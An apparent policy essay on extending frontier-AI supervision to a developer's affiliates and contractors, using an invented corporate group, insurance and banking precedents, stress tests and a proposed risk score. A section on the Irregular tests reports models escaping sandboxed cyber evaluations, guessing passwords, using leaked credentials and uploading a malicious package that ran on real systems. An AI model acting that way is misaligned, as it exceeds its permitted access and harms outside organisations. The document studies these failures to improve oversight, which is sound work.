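If a supervisor delayed one company's model by three months and approved a rival's without delay, the first company would struggle to prove unfair treatment without a shared scale for comparing the two models. Wills accepts that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. Nobody could repeat the study by Hirtle and colleagues with AI companies, because it relied on matching similar companies and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Evidence that AI supervision worked would accumulate slowly, and it might never be as good as the evidence for banks.

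This objection is a reason to have officials record their reasoning, but not a decisive reason to reject discretion, since a rule built on a bad measure can be worse than a thoughtful official's judgment. The SEC's inspector general recommended a formal system for tracking each serious concern until the firm had dealt with it. An AI supervisor could do the same from the first day, recording what concerned the staff, what they asked the developer or its parent to do, the deadline, and who decided to drop the matter. An auditor could then check whether supervisors had followed up on their concerns, though not whether they had focused on the right ones.

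## How a reviewer would assess a whole group

No AI law sets out how officials should assess a frontier developer together with its affiliates. American insurance regulators have such a procedure for insurers, and a reviewer could adapt much of it, adding some methods from banking and a few recent proposals for AI.

| Step | Main source | What exists for AI now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Map owners, subsidiaries, joint ventures and critical contracts | Insurance registration | New York's list of larger owners, from 2027 |
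| 2. Select the companies that matter for safety | None; insurance law's idea of "enterprise risk" is closest | Nothing |
| 3. Record dealings inside the group | Insurance and bank law | Nothing routine |
| 4. Check that one safety framework binds every selected company | OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general; internal audit | OpenAI's undertakings only |
| 5. Test a shock | Insurance and bank stress tests | Nothing |
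| 6. Choose remedies | Bank and insurance supervision | Incident reports, disclosure and fines, mostly for the developer |

### The insurance model

State insurance regulators began to look at holding companies in 1966 because they suspected that insurers were forming them to get around state law, according to *The Next Iteration of Holding Company Regulation* (2020), a paper by the trade association NAMIC. In 1969 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft model laws, adopted one for insurance groups. A later version, NAIC's *Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act* (2021), supplies most of the tools a reviewer would borrow.

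The Act defines enterprise risk as anything involving an affiliate that is likely to do material harm to the finances of the insurer or the whole group if not dealt with promptly. Whoever is at the top of the group must report such risks every year. The report covers major changes in strategy, internal audit findings, investigations, and changes in shareholdings of 10% or more of the votes (California Department of Insurance, *Insurance Holding Company System Model Regulation*). It is confidential (Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance). Since 2016, regulators have had to collect it to keep their NAIC accreditation (NAIC implementation guide, 2018).

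This report would be useful for AI because the parent company files it. The developer files New York's disclosure statement, and Labs, the invented developer, may not know that Parent is thinking of closing it. If Parent had to file an enterprise risk report, it would be responsible if it left that out. But exemptions can remove this benefit. Texas exempts certain charitable foundations that have controlled an insurer since 1991 or earlier, according to the state code on FindLaw. A similar exemption in an AI law might excuse the OpenAI Foundation, which has the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases.

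Large insurance groups also carry out an "own risk and solvency assessment" at least once a year. The group describes how it manages risk, estimates its losses in normal and bad conditions, and judges whether it has enough capital for its business plan. This shows whether the group could survive the dangers listed in its enterprise risk report. Regulators get a summary and can challenge the reasoning. An AI group could assess its safety commitments in the same way, but it would have to judge whether it could still keep each one, since capital alone cannot show that.

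An insurance group may have companies in a dozen states, so regulators agree on a lead state that receives the group's reports and coordinates the others. For international groups, regulators from several countries form a supervisory college to share information, divide up the work and plan for a crisis. The college has no authority of its own, and each regulator keeps its powers over the companies in its territory. AI oversight is already similarly spread out. California receives incident reports, New York will receive lists of owners, and the US Commerce Department licenses some overseas data centres. A college would let these regulators compare what they know, but it would be a weak substitute for a supervisor with authority over the group. Regulators formed a college for BCCI in the late 1980s but did not close the bank until 1991.

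### Mapping the group and selecting companies

An insurer's annual registration lists every company in its group and how the companies are related. It also lists any pledge of the insurer's shares as security for a loan to a group company. A lender that seized those shares could become the insurer's owner. An AI regulator could ask for the same information, but copying the NAIC's definitions would cause problems.

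The Act presumes control at 10% of the votes, well below the 25% in bank law. The cloud company that owns 20% of Labs would therefore count as a controller unless it filed a disclaimer describing all its relationships with Labs. The disclaimer takes effect after 30 days unless the regulator objects. This lets the regulator collect information with little effort, because the cloud company has to disclose its ties to argue that they do not amount to control.

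On the other hand, the Act disregards power that comes from an ordinary commercial contract for goods or services, so a supplier that held no shares would not appear on the map, however much Labs needed it. The Act also excludes any joint venture partnership that does nothing except own, manage, lease or develop property, which could describe a jointly owned data centre. If Compute were a partnership and a legislature copied the Act word for word, the new law might not cover Compute, even though it holds some of Labs' weights.

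Some links between companies do not appear in ownership records. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, lists several, including shared base models, cloud providers and software tools, and staff who move between laboratories. Mehta wants regulators to watch these links because a problem at one laboratory could spread to its rivals. These links are just as relevant between sister companies.

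In the invented group, the reviewer already knows about Parent, Labs, Compute, Ventures and the cloud company. The reviewer questions Parent and learns of three more: the partner that owns the other 45% of Compute, a bank that has lent Compute money against its data centre, and a start-up that uses Labs' models and in which Ventures holds a 10% stake.

The reviewer then asks four questions about each company and selects it if the answer to any of them is yes. Does it hold model weights? Can it start or stop training? Can it overrule a safety decision? Would its failure prevent Labs from keeping a safety commitment? This list is an inference from the ways suppliers, parent companies and investors can affect safety, and no regulator uses it.

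| Company | Holds weights | Can start or stop training | Can overrule a safety decision | Its failure would break a commitment | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute | Yes | Partly | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Ventures | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cloud company | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Compute's other owner | No | No | No | No | No |
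| Compute's bank | No | Only if Compute defaults | No | No | No, but read the loan |
| Start-up | No | No | No | No | No |

Ventures is on the list only because, in March, Labs gave it a copy of an unreleased model to use for trading. In February the answer to all four questions would have been no. Selecting companies once a year is therefore not enough, and the reviewer also needs to hear about the kinds of transfer that would change an answer.

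The question about failure works better if it covers only companies that Labs could not replace in time to keep its promise. Otherwise, it could bring in far too many. Labs cannot monitor its models without electricity, for example, but that is a poor reason to review the power company's safety culture.

### Recording what moves inside the group

Under the NAIC's Act, an insurer must give its regulator 30 days' notice before making a large deal with an affiliate, and the regulator can block the deal during that time. For insurers other than life insurers, a loan is large if it reaches 3% of the insurer's assets or 25% of its surplus, whichever is lower. Suppose the same rule applied to Labs, which has $600 million of assets and a surplus of $200 million. Its threshold would be $18 million, because 3% of its assets is less than the $50 million that makes up 25% of its surplus. Labs would therefore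 have to give notice before lending Ventures $50 million on Parent's orders. The Act also forbids splitting a deal to avoid the threshold, for example into three loans of $17 million, and the regulator can look at the pattern over any twelve months.

Insurance law requires notice of a guarantee if its amount exceeds a threshold or can't be calculated. Model weights have no obvious price to compare with a threshold, so by the same reasoning, labs should give notice of every transfer of a dangerous model's weights, even if the receiving company pays nothing.

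The Act also says that an insurer's records remain its property and under its control when an affiliate holds them, and that the affiliate must be able to separate them from its own. If the insurer fails, the official in charge must be able to get the records and the software they run on. A rule like this would help if Labs went bankrupt while its weights were on Compute's machines. It would not prevent a Compute employee from copying the weights, so the reviewer would also want a log of who had access to them.

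Labs may move computing power between jobs several times a day, so requiring thirty days' notice of each change would be unworkable. A monthly summary would be more practical. If the safety team received fewer chips than it asked for, the summary should name whoever made that decision, even if that person works for Parent.

Staff transfers can weaken safety without any payment appearing in the accounts. If Parent moved Labs' head of security to Ventures, a reviewer would need to know who took over the job and whether that person had the same authority. Insurance groups must put shared services into written agreements that identify who provides them, according to the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation (2025). An AI group could similarly list who is responsible for each safety commitment, and the list would be short and easy to update.

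### Checking that one safety framework binds them all

The closest existing model for this step is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose authority covers the affiliates OpenAI controls. If a group has no such committee, the reviewer would look for the document that requires each selected company to do its part in keeping each promise in the developer's safety framework.

Suppose Labs has promised that two people must approve any copying of model weights. Its staff rules and its contract with the cloud company both require this. But the contract with Compute mentions only "industry-standard security", and Ventures' licence covers price and secrecy but not approval. Labs has also promised that its safety committee can stop a release, but Parent's board has never agreed to respect the committee's decisions, and Parent can replace Labs' directors. The framework therefore fully binds only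 two of the five companies.

The cloud company needs to adopt only the terms of Labs' framework on security, access and emergency shutdown, because most of the framework has nothing to do with running a data centre. Parent needs different terms, such as a promise to record its reasons if it overrules the committee.

Contracts and promises also have to work in practice. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a team that would check this from inside the developer. Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report to its board, so the managers they inspect are not their bosses. Large listed companies and banks normally have them. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels of audit:

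- Model-level audits check whether tests for dangerous capabilities give reliable results and whether the model's safeguards work.
- System-level audits cover the surrounding controls, such as access to weights, monitoring and incident response.
- Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions about safety, who can override them, and whether the board gets the right information.

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and stay relevant for longer, but a company can have good procedures that nobody follows. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the American credit bureau, which had written policies for handling security problems but still failed to fix a known flaw that hackers exploited in 2017. For Parent's group, an auditor might confirm that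 Ventures had signed a rule requiring two approvals to copy the weights, then ask a Ventures technician to try copying them without anyone else's approval.

Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The internal team would handle the most sensitive material, and the specialists would add expertise and some independence. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, which may be too slow for AI. A faster review could follow an incident or a sudden reorganisation and reach limited conclusions in six to eight weeks.

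The proposal is for a single developer and its board, so the auditor's access to affiliates would depend on which company's board the auditor reported to. An auditor who reported to Labs' board could read the licence that Labs gave Ventures but would have no right to enter Ventures' server room. An auditor who reported to Parent's board could probably inspect every company that Parent controls, though Compute's other owner might object, but would be working for the company most likely to overrule Labs. Neither auditor could inspect the cloud company unless the contract with it allowed this.

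A reasonable compromise would be for Parent's auditor to send her findings to Labs' independent directors as well. An optional section of the NAIC's Act requires at least a third of an insurer's directors to be neither employees nor controlling owners of any company in the group. Without a rule like that, Labs might have no independent directors.

Corporate ties can also affect how much a safety test should count. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model to find its weaknesses, then reducing the total for testers who lack independence or full access. In Mehta's example, an outside contractor allowed to fine-tune the model spends 400 hours on it. With weights of 0.7 for independence and 0.7 for access, these count as 196 hours. If the contractor turned out to be a sister company and received the same independence weight as the developer's own team, 0.3, the total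 would fall to 84. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and the independence weights have no firmer basis. Still, it seems right that a test by Ventures should not count as an outside evaluation of Labs.

### Testing the loss of the main supplier

Insurance regulators ask some large groups to calculate how they would pay their bills in a crisis, and bank regulators run similar tests. A safety reviewer would test whether a group could keep its safety commitments after a shock, so the reviewer would look at more than the group's finances.

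Labs uses 10,000 chips, 7,000 from the cloud company and 3,000 from Compute. Suppose the cloud company stops serving Labs without warning. If Labs gives priority to safety, it can divide the remaining 3,000 chips as follows.

| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | 5,000 | 0 |
| Serving customers | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Monitoring released models | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety testing | 500 | 500 |
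| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 |

Labs can keep up its monitoring and testing, but it can serve only 43% of its customers. If revenue falls in proportion, it drops from $25 million a month to about $10.7 million. Labs' costs apart from the cloud contract are about $20.8 million a month, so it would lose about $10.1 million a month. Its $60 million in cash would last nearly six months.

This assumes Labs stops paying for the service it has lost. If the supply contract requires payment regardless, Labs owes another $33 million a month and runs out of money in about six weeks, so that clause matters more than anything in its safety budget.

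Parent has a recovery plan under which Compute would give Labs 4,000 of the 16,000 chips it now rents to outsiders. Compute earns about $25,000 a year from each of those chips, and its bank can demand immediate repayment of its loan if outside revenue falls below $350 million. Moving 4,000 chips would cut outside revenue from $400 million to $300 million and break the loan terms. Compute can move at most 2,000 without falling below the limit. A reviewer who looked only at Labs would not see this problem and would probably find the plan reassuring.

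Two thousand chips would let Labs serve all its customers again, but not resume training. Compute's customers are also entitled to three months' notice before it takes their chips away. Labs can last that long if it does not have to pay the cloud company, and if Parent has not already lent $50 million of its cash to Ventures. The group can therefore survive this shock only if Parent accepts a long pause in training, and the reviewer would want Parent to agree to that in advance.

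A test like this covers only the scenario somebody thought to include, as the liquidity test for Bear Stearns did. The reviewer should change the scenario from year to year and choose some without telling the group beforehand. Other scenarios might include the theft of weights from Compute or a sudden demand for cash by Ventures' lenders.

### A score for how much damage a model could do

The reviewer needs some way to decide which models deserve the most attention. Mehta's proposed score, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how far the harm could spread if a model acted against its developer's intentions:

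ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in operations. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry, which can use any tool, work for long periods and reach many networks. R is the share of other systems and users that the model could affect, also on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model. A high score would lead to stricter controls, such as less network access, slower expansion or an independent evaluation.

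Mehta designed the score for models that laboratories use internally for research, testing and production, but does not specify whether a sister company's use counts as internal. Suppose Labs trained its unreleased model with 4 × 10^26 operations and the reviewer rates its autonomy at 0.75. Use by Labs' staff gives the model a reach of 0.10. Compute's use of it to schedule work for outside customers adds 0.06, and Ventures' use of it for trading adds 0.04.

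| Whose use counts | C | A | R | ECAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs only | 4 × 10^26 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Labs, Compute and Ventures | 4 × 10^26 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 6 × 10^25 |

Including the sister companies doubles R, which doubles the score. The strictest tier in Mehta's illustration starts at 5 × 10^25, so the model would be in that tier only if the reviewer counted them. Mehta also proposes that the regulator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes, so Labs' transfer to Ventures in March would have prompted a recalculation.

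ECAR also gives companies a reason to disclose information. If a developer reveals too little, the regulator estimates a range for each factor and uses the highest value. In Mehta's worked example, a model scores 3.15 × 10^25 on the best estimates but about 6.4 × 10^25 on the cautious ones, enough to put it in the top tier. If Ventures refused to describe its trading system and R might be as high as 0.30, Labs' model would score 9 × 10^25. The reviewer could do this without any power over Ventures, and Labs and Parent would have good reason to persuade Ventures to answer.

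But the score is much less precise than it looks. Nobody has calibrated A or R against real incidents, and Mehta describes all the thresholds in the example as illustrative. The range for R in that example, from 0.10 to 0.25, is wider than the effect of adding Compute and Ventures. Two competent reviewers could disagree by a factor of two about Labs' model alone, before considering affiliates. Mehta proposes standard tables so that any trained evaluator would assign the same values, but these don't exist yet.

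Because reach is measured against the industry leader, Labs' score can change even when its model does not. If a rival doubled the reach of the most widely deployed model, Labs' R would fall from 0.20 to 0.10 and its score would halve. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage for monitoring the whole industry, but it is a disadvantage when deciding whether Ventures has secured a particular model.

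Multiplying the factors can also hide a danger. A powerful model with no outside connections has an R near zero, so its score is near zero even if a thief could easily copy its weights. Mehta sets a minimum value of R for very capable models, which partly solves this. But the score would still leave out how many companies held copies, which is a serious omission for Parent's group, where the weights are on four companies' machines.

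Banks have gamed similar measures by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Regulators responded with a floor, so a bank's total cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests publishing the developer's score beside a standardised one so that outsiders could see the gap. Mehta answers the objection that all this might give false assurance by saying that trial exercises should test the measures before anyone relies on them. Until someone runs those trials, ECAR is better for prompting questions about who uses a model than for deciding what a company must do.

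### Remedies and the powers behind them

The reviewer should start with the mildest remedy that would solve the problem and keep stronger ones for companies that do not cooperate. Asking a company to report something imposes little burden, but ring-fencing it may change how the whole group does business.

Wills gives the fullest account of the powers an AI supervisor might have. The law would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at any level and examine new products before release. Their responses would range from sharing good safety practices among developers to revoking a developer's licence in extreme cases. An earlier proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), includes a similar range of measures, such as site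 investigations, audits and publicly naming companies that break the rules.

Because these powers apply only to developers, a supervisor could ask Labs about Ventures but could not necessarily question Ventures itself. The scope of supervision would also depend on how each group was organised. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, his longer article, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples of developers. Supervising Meta would cover the parent of its group, but Google DeepMind's parent would be outside the arrangement unless the law also covered it.

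The supervisor could get around this by using the ban on unsupervised training. It could refuse Labs permission to train unless Parent agreed to answer questions and make its subsidiaries answer too. Insurance law has a similar rule. Anyone who wants to buy control of an insurer must acknowledge that they and the companies they control in the group will give the regulator whatever information it needs to assess enterprise risk. Such a condition seems better than giving AI officials a general power over all affiliates, because Parent would know the terms before Labs started training.

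Wills warns that supervisors may gradually take on more than they can handle and neglect the worst risks. Adding affiliates could cause this, which is the best reason to apply the four selection questions strictly.

Mehta goes further than Wills in proposing a special tier for institutions whose failure would threaten the wider AI industry. The proposal's text describes the tier as being for laboratories, but a summary of the scheme adds major compute providers. Under the summary's version, the cloud company might face strict requirements regardless of its connection with Labs.

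Existing AI laws offer little beyond the milder remedies, and even these can be uncertain. European law requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the duty depends heavily on how the law defines an incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty was unclear. Extending the duty to Compute would help little until officials decided what Compute must report.

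Ring-fencing needs particular care because it can further weaken a company that is already weak. Suppose the reviewer ordered Labs to put $50 million, a year's spending on safety testing and security, in an account that Parent could not withdraw from. If the cloud company then cut off service, Labs would have only $10 million for everything else. That would last about seven weeks, but Labs needs to survive for three months before Compute's chips arrive. Protecting $25 million instead would cover six months of safety work and leave enough to run the rest of the company for nearly as long.

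### The finding on Parent's group

After all six steps, the reviewer might produce a one-page finding like this one.

Labs can probably keep its safety commitments if it loses its main supplier, provided that Parent leaves Labs' cash alone and accepts a pause in training. Parent is not currently obliged to do either. The most urgent problem is that Ventures holds an unreleased model without adequate security terms.

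| Problem | What the reviewer wants | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ventures' licence has no rule on copying weights | Ventures deletes its copy or accepts Labs' security rules and an inspection | 14 days |
| Parent wants Labs to lend Ventures $50 million | Parent drops the loan, and Labs puts $25 million in a protected account | Before any money moves |
| Compute's contract is vague about security | Compute accepts the two-person rule and keeps a log of access | 30 days |
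| Parent can overrule the safety committee without explanation | Parent sends written reasons to Labs' independent directors and the regulator | 60 days |
| The recovery plan would break the terms of Compute's loan | Parent limits the plan to 2,000 chips and puts training last in the order of priority | 60 days |
| Labs may have to pay for cloud services it does not receive | Labs renegotiates the clause or finds another source of cash for three months | 90 days |

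The cloud company has accepted the relevant security terms, and only the payment clause needs further review. The reviewer has no further questions for the start-up or Compute's other owner.

The reviewer is fairly confident about the finances, having read the contracts and the loan agreement, but less confident about security at Compute, because nobody has tested its controls. The reviewer did not examine how dangerous the model is, which requires separate testing at Labs.

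The reviewer can only request these changes, because no current state AI law would let it order them directly. If Ventures misses the 14-day deadline, the reviewer will ask Labs to withdraw the licence and, if Labs' own framework required better security, will inform the state attorney general. The reviewer will reopen the finding if another company receives the weights, if control of Compute changes, or if Labs starts a larger training run.

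## How far review should reach

The reviewer of Parent's group picked five of the eight companies by looking at how each could affect Labs' safety. A legislature has to decide who must answer a reviewer before anyone has looked at a particular group. It could cover only the developer, every company under common control with the developer, every company that does safety-critical work regardless of who owns it, or the whole group together with its finances.

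### Four boundaries

The best case for reviewing **the developer alone** is that the developer can be held responsible for everything others do on its behalf. Labs chose the cloud company, signed the contract and decided what to store there. If someone steals the weights from the cloud company's servers, Labs should not be able to excuse itself by blaming its supplier. The reviewer also deals with only one company, the one that knows the model best. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their safety duties on the developer alone, although neither holds it responsible for its suppliers to this extent.

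The case for **common control** as the boundary is that a parent can order its companies to move money, staff and weights between them, and contracts between sister companies give little protection against such an order. The proposed FRONTIER Act would use this boundary for emergency orders, and OpenAI's safety committee has authority over the affiliates OpenAI controls. Neither arrangement provides for officials to review every affiliate routinely.

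A boundary based on **function** would start with a list of the work that matters, such as storing weights, running training and testing for dangerous capabilities. Officials would review whoever does that work, and only for that work. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose this, but they give a reason for it when they argue that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model, which the developer may delegate to other companies. The proposal by Heim and colleagues covers one such function, supplying compute, and would apply whether or not suppliers own shares in their customers. The Bank Service Company Act, an American banking law, goes further by letting regulators examine work that a bank has contracted out as if the bank were doing it on its own premises.

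The argument for reviewing **the whole group, including its finances**, is that safety promises cost money for years and other companies in the group can use that money up. Ventures could pass a security inspection a week before its lenders took the cash that Parent had meant for Labs. Bank and insurance supervisors assess groups this way, but no AI law provides for this. Mehta would scale requirements to a laboratory's whole footprint, but his definition covers its capabilities, its computing power and how many others rely on it, and does not mention its affiliates' debts.

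The table below applies the boundaries to five kinds of company. "Contract only" means the reviewer can read the developer's agreement with a company but cannot question the company.

| Case | Developer alone | Common control | Safety-critical function | Whole group and finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house data centre | Covered, unless the parent moves it into another company | Covered | Covered | Covered, with its debts |
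| Minority shareholder that supplies compute | Contract only | Contract only | Covered for that service | Contract only, with what the developer owes |
| Venture fund | Contract only | Covered | Covered while it holds a model's weights | Covered, with its borrowing |
| Unrelated business of a conglomerate | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered, with its profits and debts |
| Outside evaluation contractor | Contract only | Contract only | Covered for its tests | Contract only |

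Common control gives the worst results in these cases. It would cover a hotel chain that Parent happened to own, but not the cloud company that stores Labs' weights or the contractor that tests them. The functional boundary gives sensible results in all five cases for security and testing, but it leaves out funding. A list of safety-critical functions would not include Starlink, though a reviewer would want to know how long SpaceX could keep paying for xAI's security if Starlink's profits fell. For that, the reviewer would need a few financial figures from SpaceX but would not need to inspect its satellites.

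A functional boundary is also the hardest to write into law. A company knows who owns it, but a small software firm may not know that its product protects a frontier model. The statute could require the developer to name the companies that do each kind of listed work and to notify them. Most developers would name far fewer companies than they have affiliates.

### The tests run by Irregular

Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, is a real example of the outside contractor in the table. It tests unreleased models to find out how well they could carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during tests run with Irregular.

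Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the break-ins to a single test. The model had to help a malicious employee of an invented company get sensitive data from a production database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name and checked it, but missed a little-known real website with the same name. They had also left internet access on by mistake. The model's instructions gave it addresses inside the simulated network, and it stayed there in nearly every run. In fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, a model attacked a real target.

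Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of this from Irregular. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that it guessed passwords until it got into one, and entered the other two with login details it had found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google thought the incidents did not warrant public disclosure because they had done the companies no harm.

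Nothing reported about Irregular's ownership suggests that any of the four laboratories controls it. Two venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, led its $80 million funding round in 2025. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* also names a few individual investors, including the chief executive of Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. His personal stake falls far short of giving Google control. A review of every company in Google's group, including their finances, would not have covered Irregular.

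Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the public misread these events as four laboratories losing control of four models. In Constantin's view, the cause was one badly configured test, so the problem was how the laboratories managed a supplier rather than what the models could do. This is mostly right, and Irregular also calls it one issue. But the models' conduct still matters once a barrier has failed. According to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

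Reviewing only the developers might have uncovered the fault. Anthropic found it by searching its own data, and then told Irregular. A reviewer could have pressed every laboratory to search its own data too, or asked Anthropic how it knew that its model had no internet access during the test. But the reviewer would have had no way of knowing that other laboratories' models had taken the same test.

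On 7 August, a week after Anthropic disclosed the problem, Martin asked Irregular whether it had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular declined to say. Sabin reports that it had already notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Irregular published its own account in August and wrote that it had timed this to follow public comments "from all relevant customers". Google confirmed its three cases only on 18 September. An official with the right to question Irregular could have had the full list at the beginning of August, and so known how far the problem went six or seven weeks sooner, though this would not have prevented the break-ins in May.

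Preventing them would have required an inspection beforehand. An inspector could have tried to open an outside web page from inside the test, which takes a minute. But Irregular deliberately allows controlled internet access in some tests, because real attackers use the internet. The inspector would therefore also have needed to know which tests were supposed to have access. The laboratories and Irregular seem to have been unsure of this too. A source told Sabin that they were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards.

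Government testers have made similar mistakes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet controls, began monitoring runs in real time, and resumed most of its work around the start of October. A boundary based on function should therefore include public testers too, and someone outside the institute would have to review them.

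After a failure, an inspector can also check whether a contractor has made the repairs it claims. Irregular's account gives no dates for its corrective measures and names nobody responsible for them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," a critic told The Record. The four laboratories can question Irregular themselves, but the public has to rely on their answers.

### Objections to wide reach

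**Staff.** In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups, or 120 to 160 in all. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems, so the same staffing would take 75 to 200 people. A team of 18 split evenly among the eight companies the reviewer found around Labs would have about two people for Labs.

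A sensible team would concentrate on the parts of a group that matter, as the Federal Reserve's teams did. They had 15 to 20 people for each bank group, and most of those groups owned hundreds of companies. They also had help from other agencies, which had their own examiners in the same banks. Financial analysts are easier to hire than people who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities, so a team could add a few without taking anyone away from the models. But the head of the team would still have to read the analysts' reports as well as those on the models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that officials' time, attention and technical competence would be scarce even if money were unlimited.

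Cost also matters for the companies being reviewed. Irregular has about 35 employees, according to Globes, so a review team the size of those used for banks would be roughly half as large as the company itself. Bank supervisors usually charge their costs to the firms they supervise. If AI officials charged small evaluators the same way, some might give up the work, and developers would have fewer independent testers to choose from. It would be better to charge the developers and to inspect a shared contractor once for all its customers.

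**Capture.** Supervisors who spend years with a company may come to see things as its managers do, or may go easy on it in the hope of a job there. Reviewing a whole group gives officials more possible employers, such as its fund or its cloud business. Mehta proposes a waiting period before officials can join a laboratory and public disclosure of private meetings. Both rules would have to cover the affiliates too, or an official barred from Labs could take a job at Ventures.

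Wills recommends moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, and examining one issue across several companies at once. The second measure suits contractors particularly well, because a team that compared how every developer tests for hacking ability would soon have noticed that Irregular worked for four of them. Capture is a danger however far review reaches, and neither remedy requires review to be narrow.

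Mehta also considers the opposite danger, that the overseer abuses its power. Officials might use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, or punish those that have fallen out of political favour. This seems the most serious objection to reviewing whole groups. If the government disliked what people were posting on the social network X, an official with a general right to inspect every company in xAI's group could demand X's internal records on the pretext of checking Grok's safety. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how the information may be used, court review of important decisions, and powers that lapse unless the legislature renews them. A narrower scope of review would protect X more reliably than these safeguards, because the official would have no right to demand the records.

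The cloud company might not have bought 20% of Labs if the purchase had exposed it to an open-ended review. It could have sold computing power without taking shares, and Labs would have had to raise $500 million elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms. No one knows how often this would happen. Compliance costs alone would probably not have deterred the cloud company, since even $2 million a year is only 0.4% of its investment. Investors are likely to worry more about what officials might demand later, which is a reason to fix the questions in advance. A functional boundary also avoids penalising investment itself, because the cloud company would answer the same questions about its data centres with or without the shares.

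Inspecting contractors could blur responsibility for safety. If officials inspected Irregular and found its tests satisfactory, a developer might stop checking them. After an accident, the developer could blame the contractor, and the contractor could blame the inspector. The confusion in 2026 arose without any inspector, so keeping review narrow would not prevent it. The law could reduce the problem by keeping the developer liable for the whole test, whatever officials had said about the contractor. Each contract should also name one person who decides whether a test may reach the internet.

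When officials check whether a company can pay its debts, its lenders may take this as an implied promise that the government will rescue it. Suppose Labs wants to borrow $500 million. Lenders would charge 10% if they expected to bear any loss themselves, but might accept 7% if they expected a rescue, which would save Labs $15 million a year. Labs could then afford a larger cloud contract, and its failure would do more damage.

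The events of 2008 only partly support this objection. The US government rescued AIG even though protecting the company from its own mistakes was hardly part of its supervisor's job. Lehman Brothers was in the same voluntary supervision programme as Bear Stearns, but it went bankrupt without a rescue. Governments seem to have acted mainly because they feared the damage a collapse would do. Still, supervision could add to lenders' expectations of a rescue, so a reviewer should have no power to lend or to guarantee debts. The reviewer could also check only whether Labs's money for guarding its weights is safe from creditors, rather than whether Labs as a whole is financially sound.

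A rescue would achieve less in AI than in banking. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but Mehta points out that nothing comparable could undo the harm once a misaligned system had spread. He proposes that laboratories prepare plans for safely shutting down or retiring a model, similar to the "living wills" in which large banks describe how they could fail in an orderly way. Checking such a plan for Labs would mean looking at some of Parent's finances, but the review would prepare for Labs to close and give lenders little reason to expect a rescue.

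One objection to a broad review is that it would duplicate existing work, since competition, securities and export authorities already examine many of these companies. A safety reviewer should therefore begin with existing filings, rather than ask SpaceX, for example, for accounts it has already filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the other authorities have different purposes. The CMA studied Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, securities officials protect investors, and export officials want to know which country a customer comes from. None of them is responsible for checking whether a fund's copy of a model is secure or whether a test contractor has disconnected the internet. Duplication is a strong objection to a fresh financial review of a listed company, a weaker one for private companies such as OpenAI, and weaker still for contractors. Legislatures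 would also have to let the authorities share confidential information with the reviewer, who would otherwise have to request it again.

### Objections to narrow reach

If officials inspect only the developer, risky work may move to a company they do not inspect. A company could split itself deliberately to stay under a threshold, but work could also move through ordinary business decisions. For example, a manager at Labs who expects officials to object to an experiment could ask Ventures to run it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a powerful model to trade in financial markets, and note that the danger may depend on the other systems, strategies and staff it uses alongside the model. In Parent's group, those other systems, strategies and staff all belong to Ventures.

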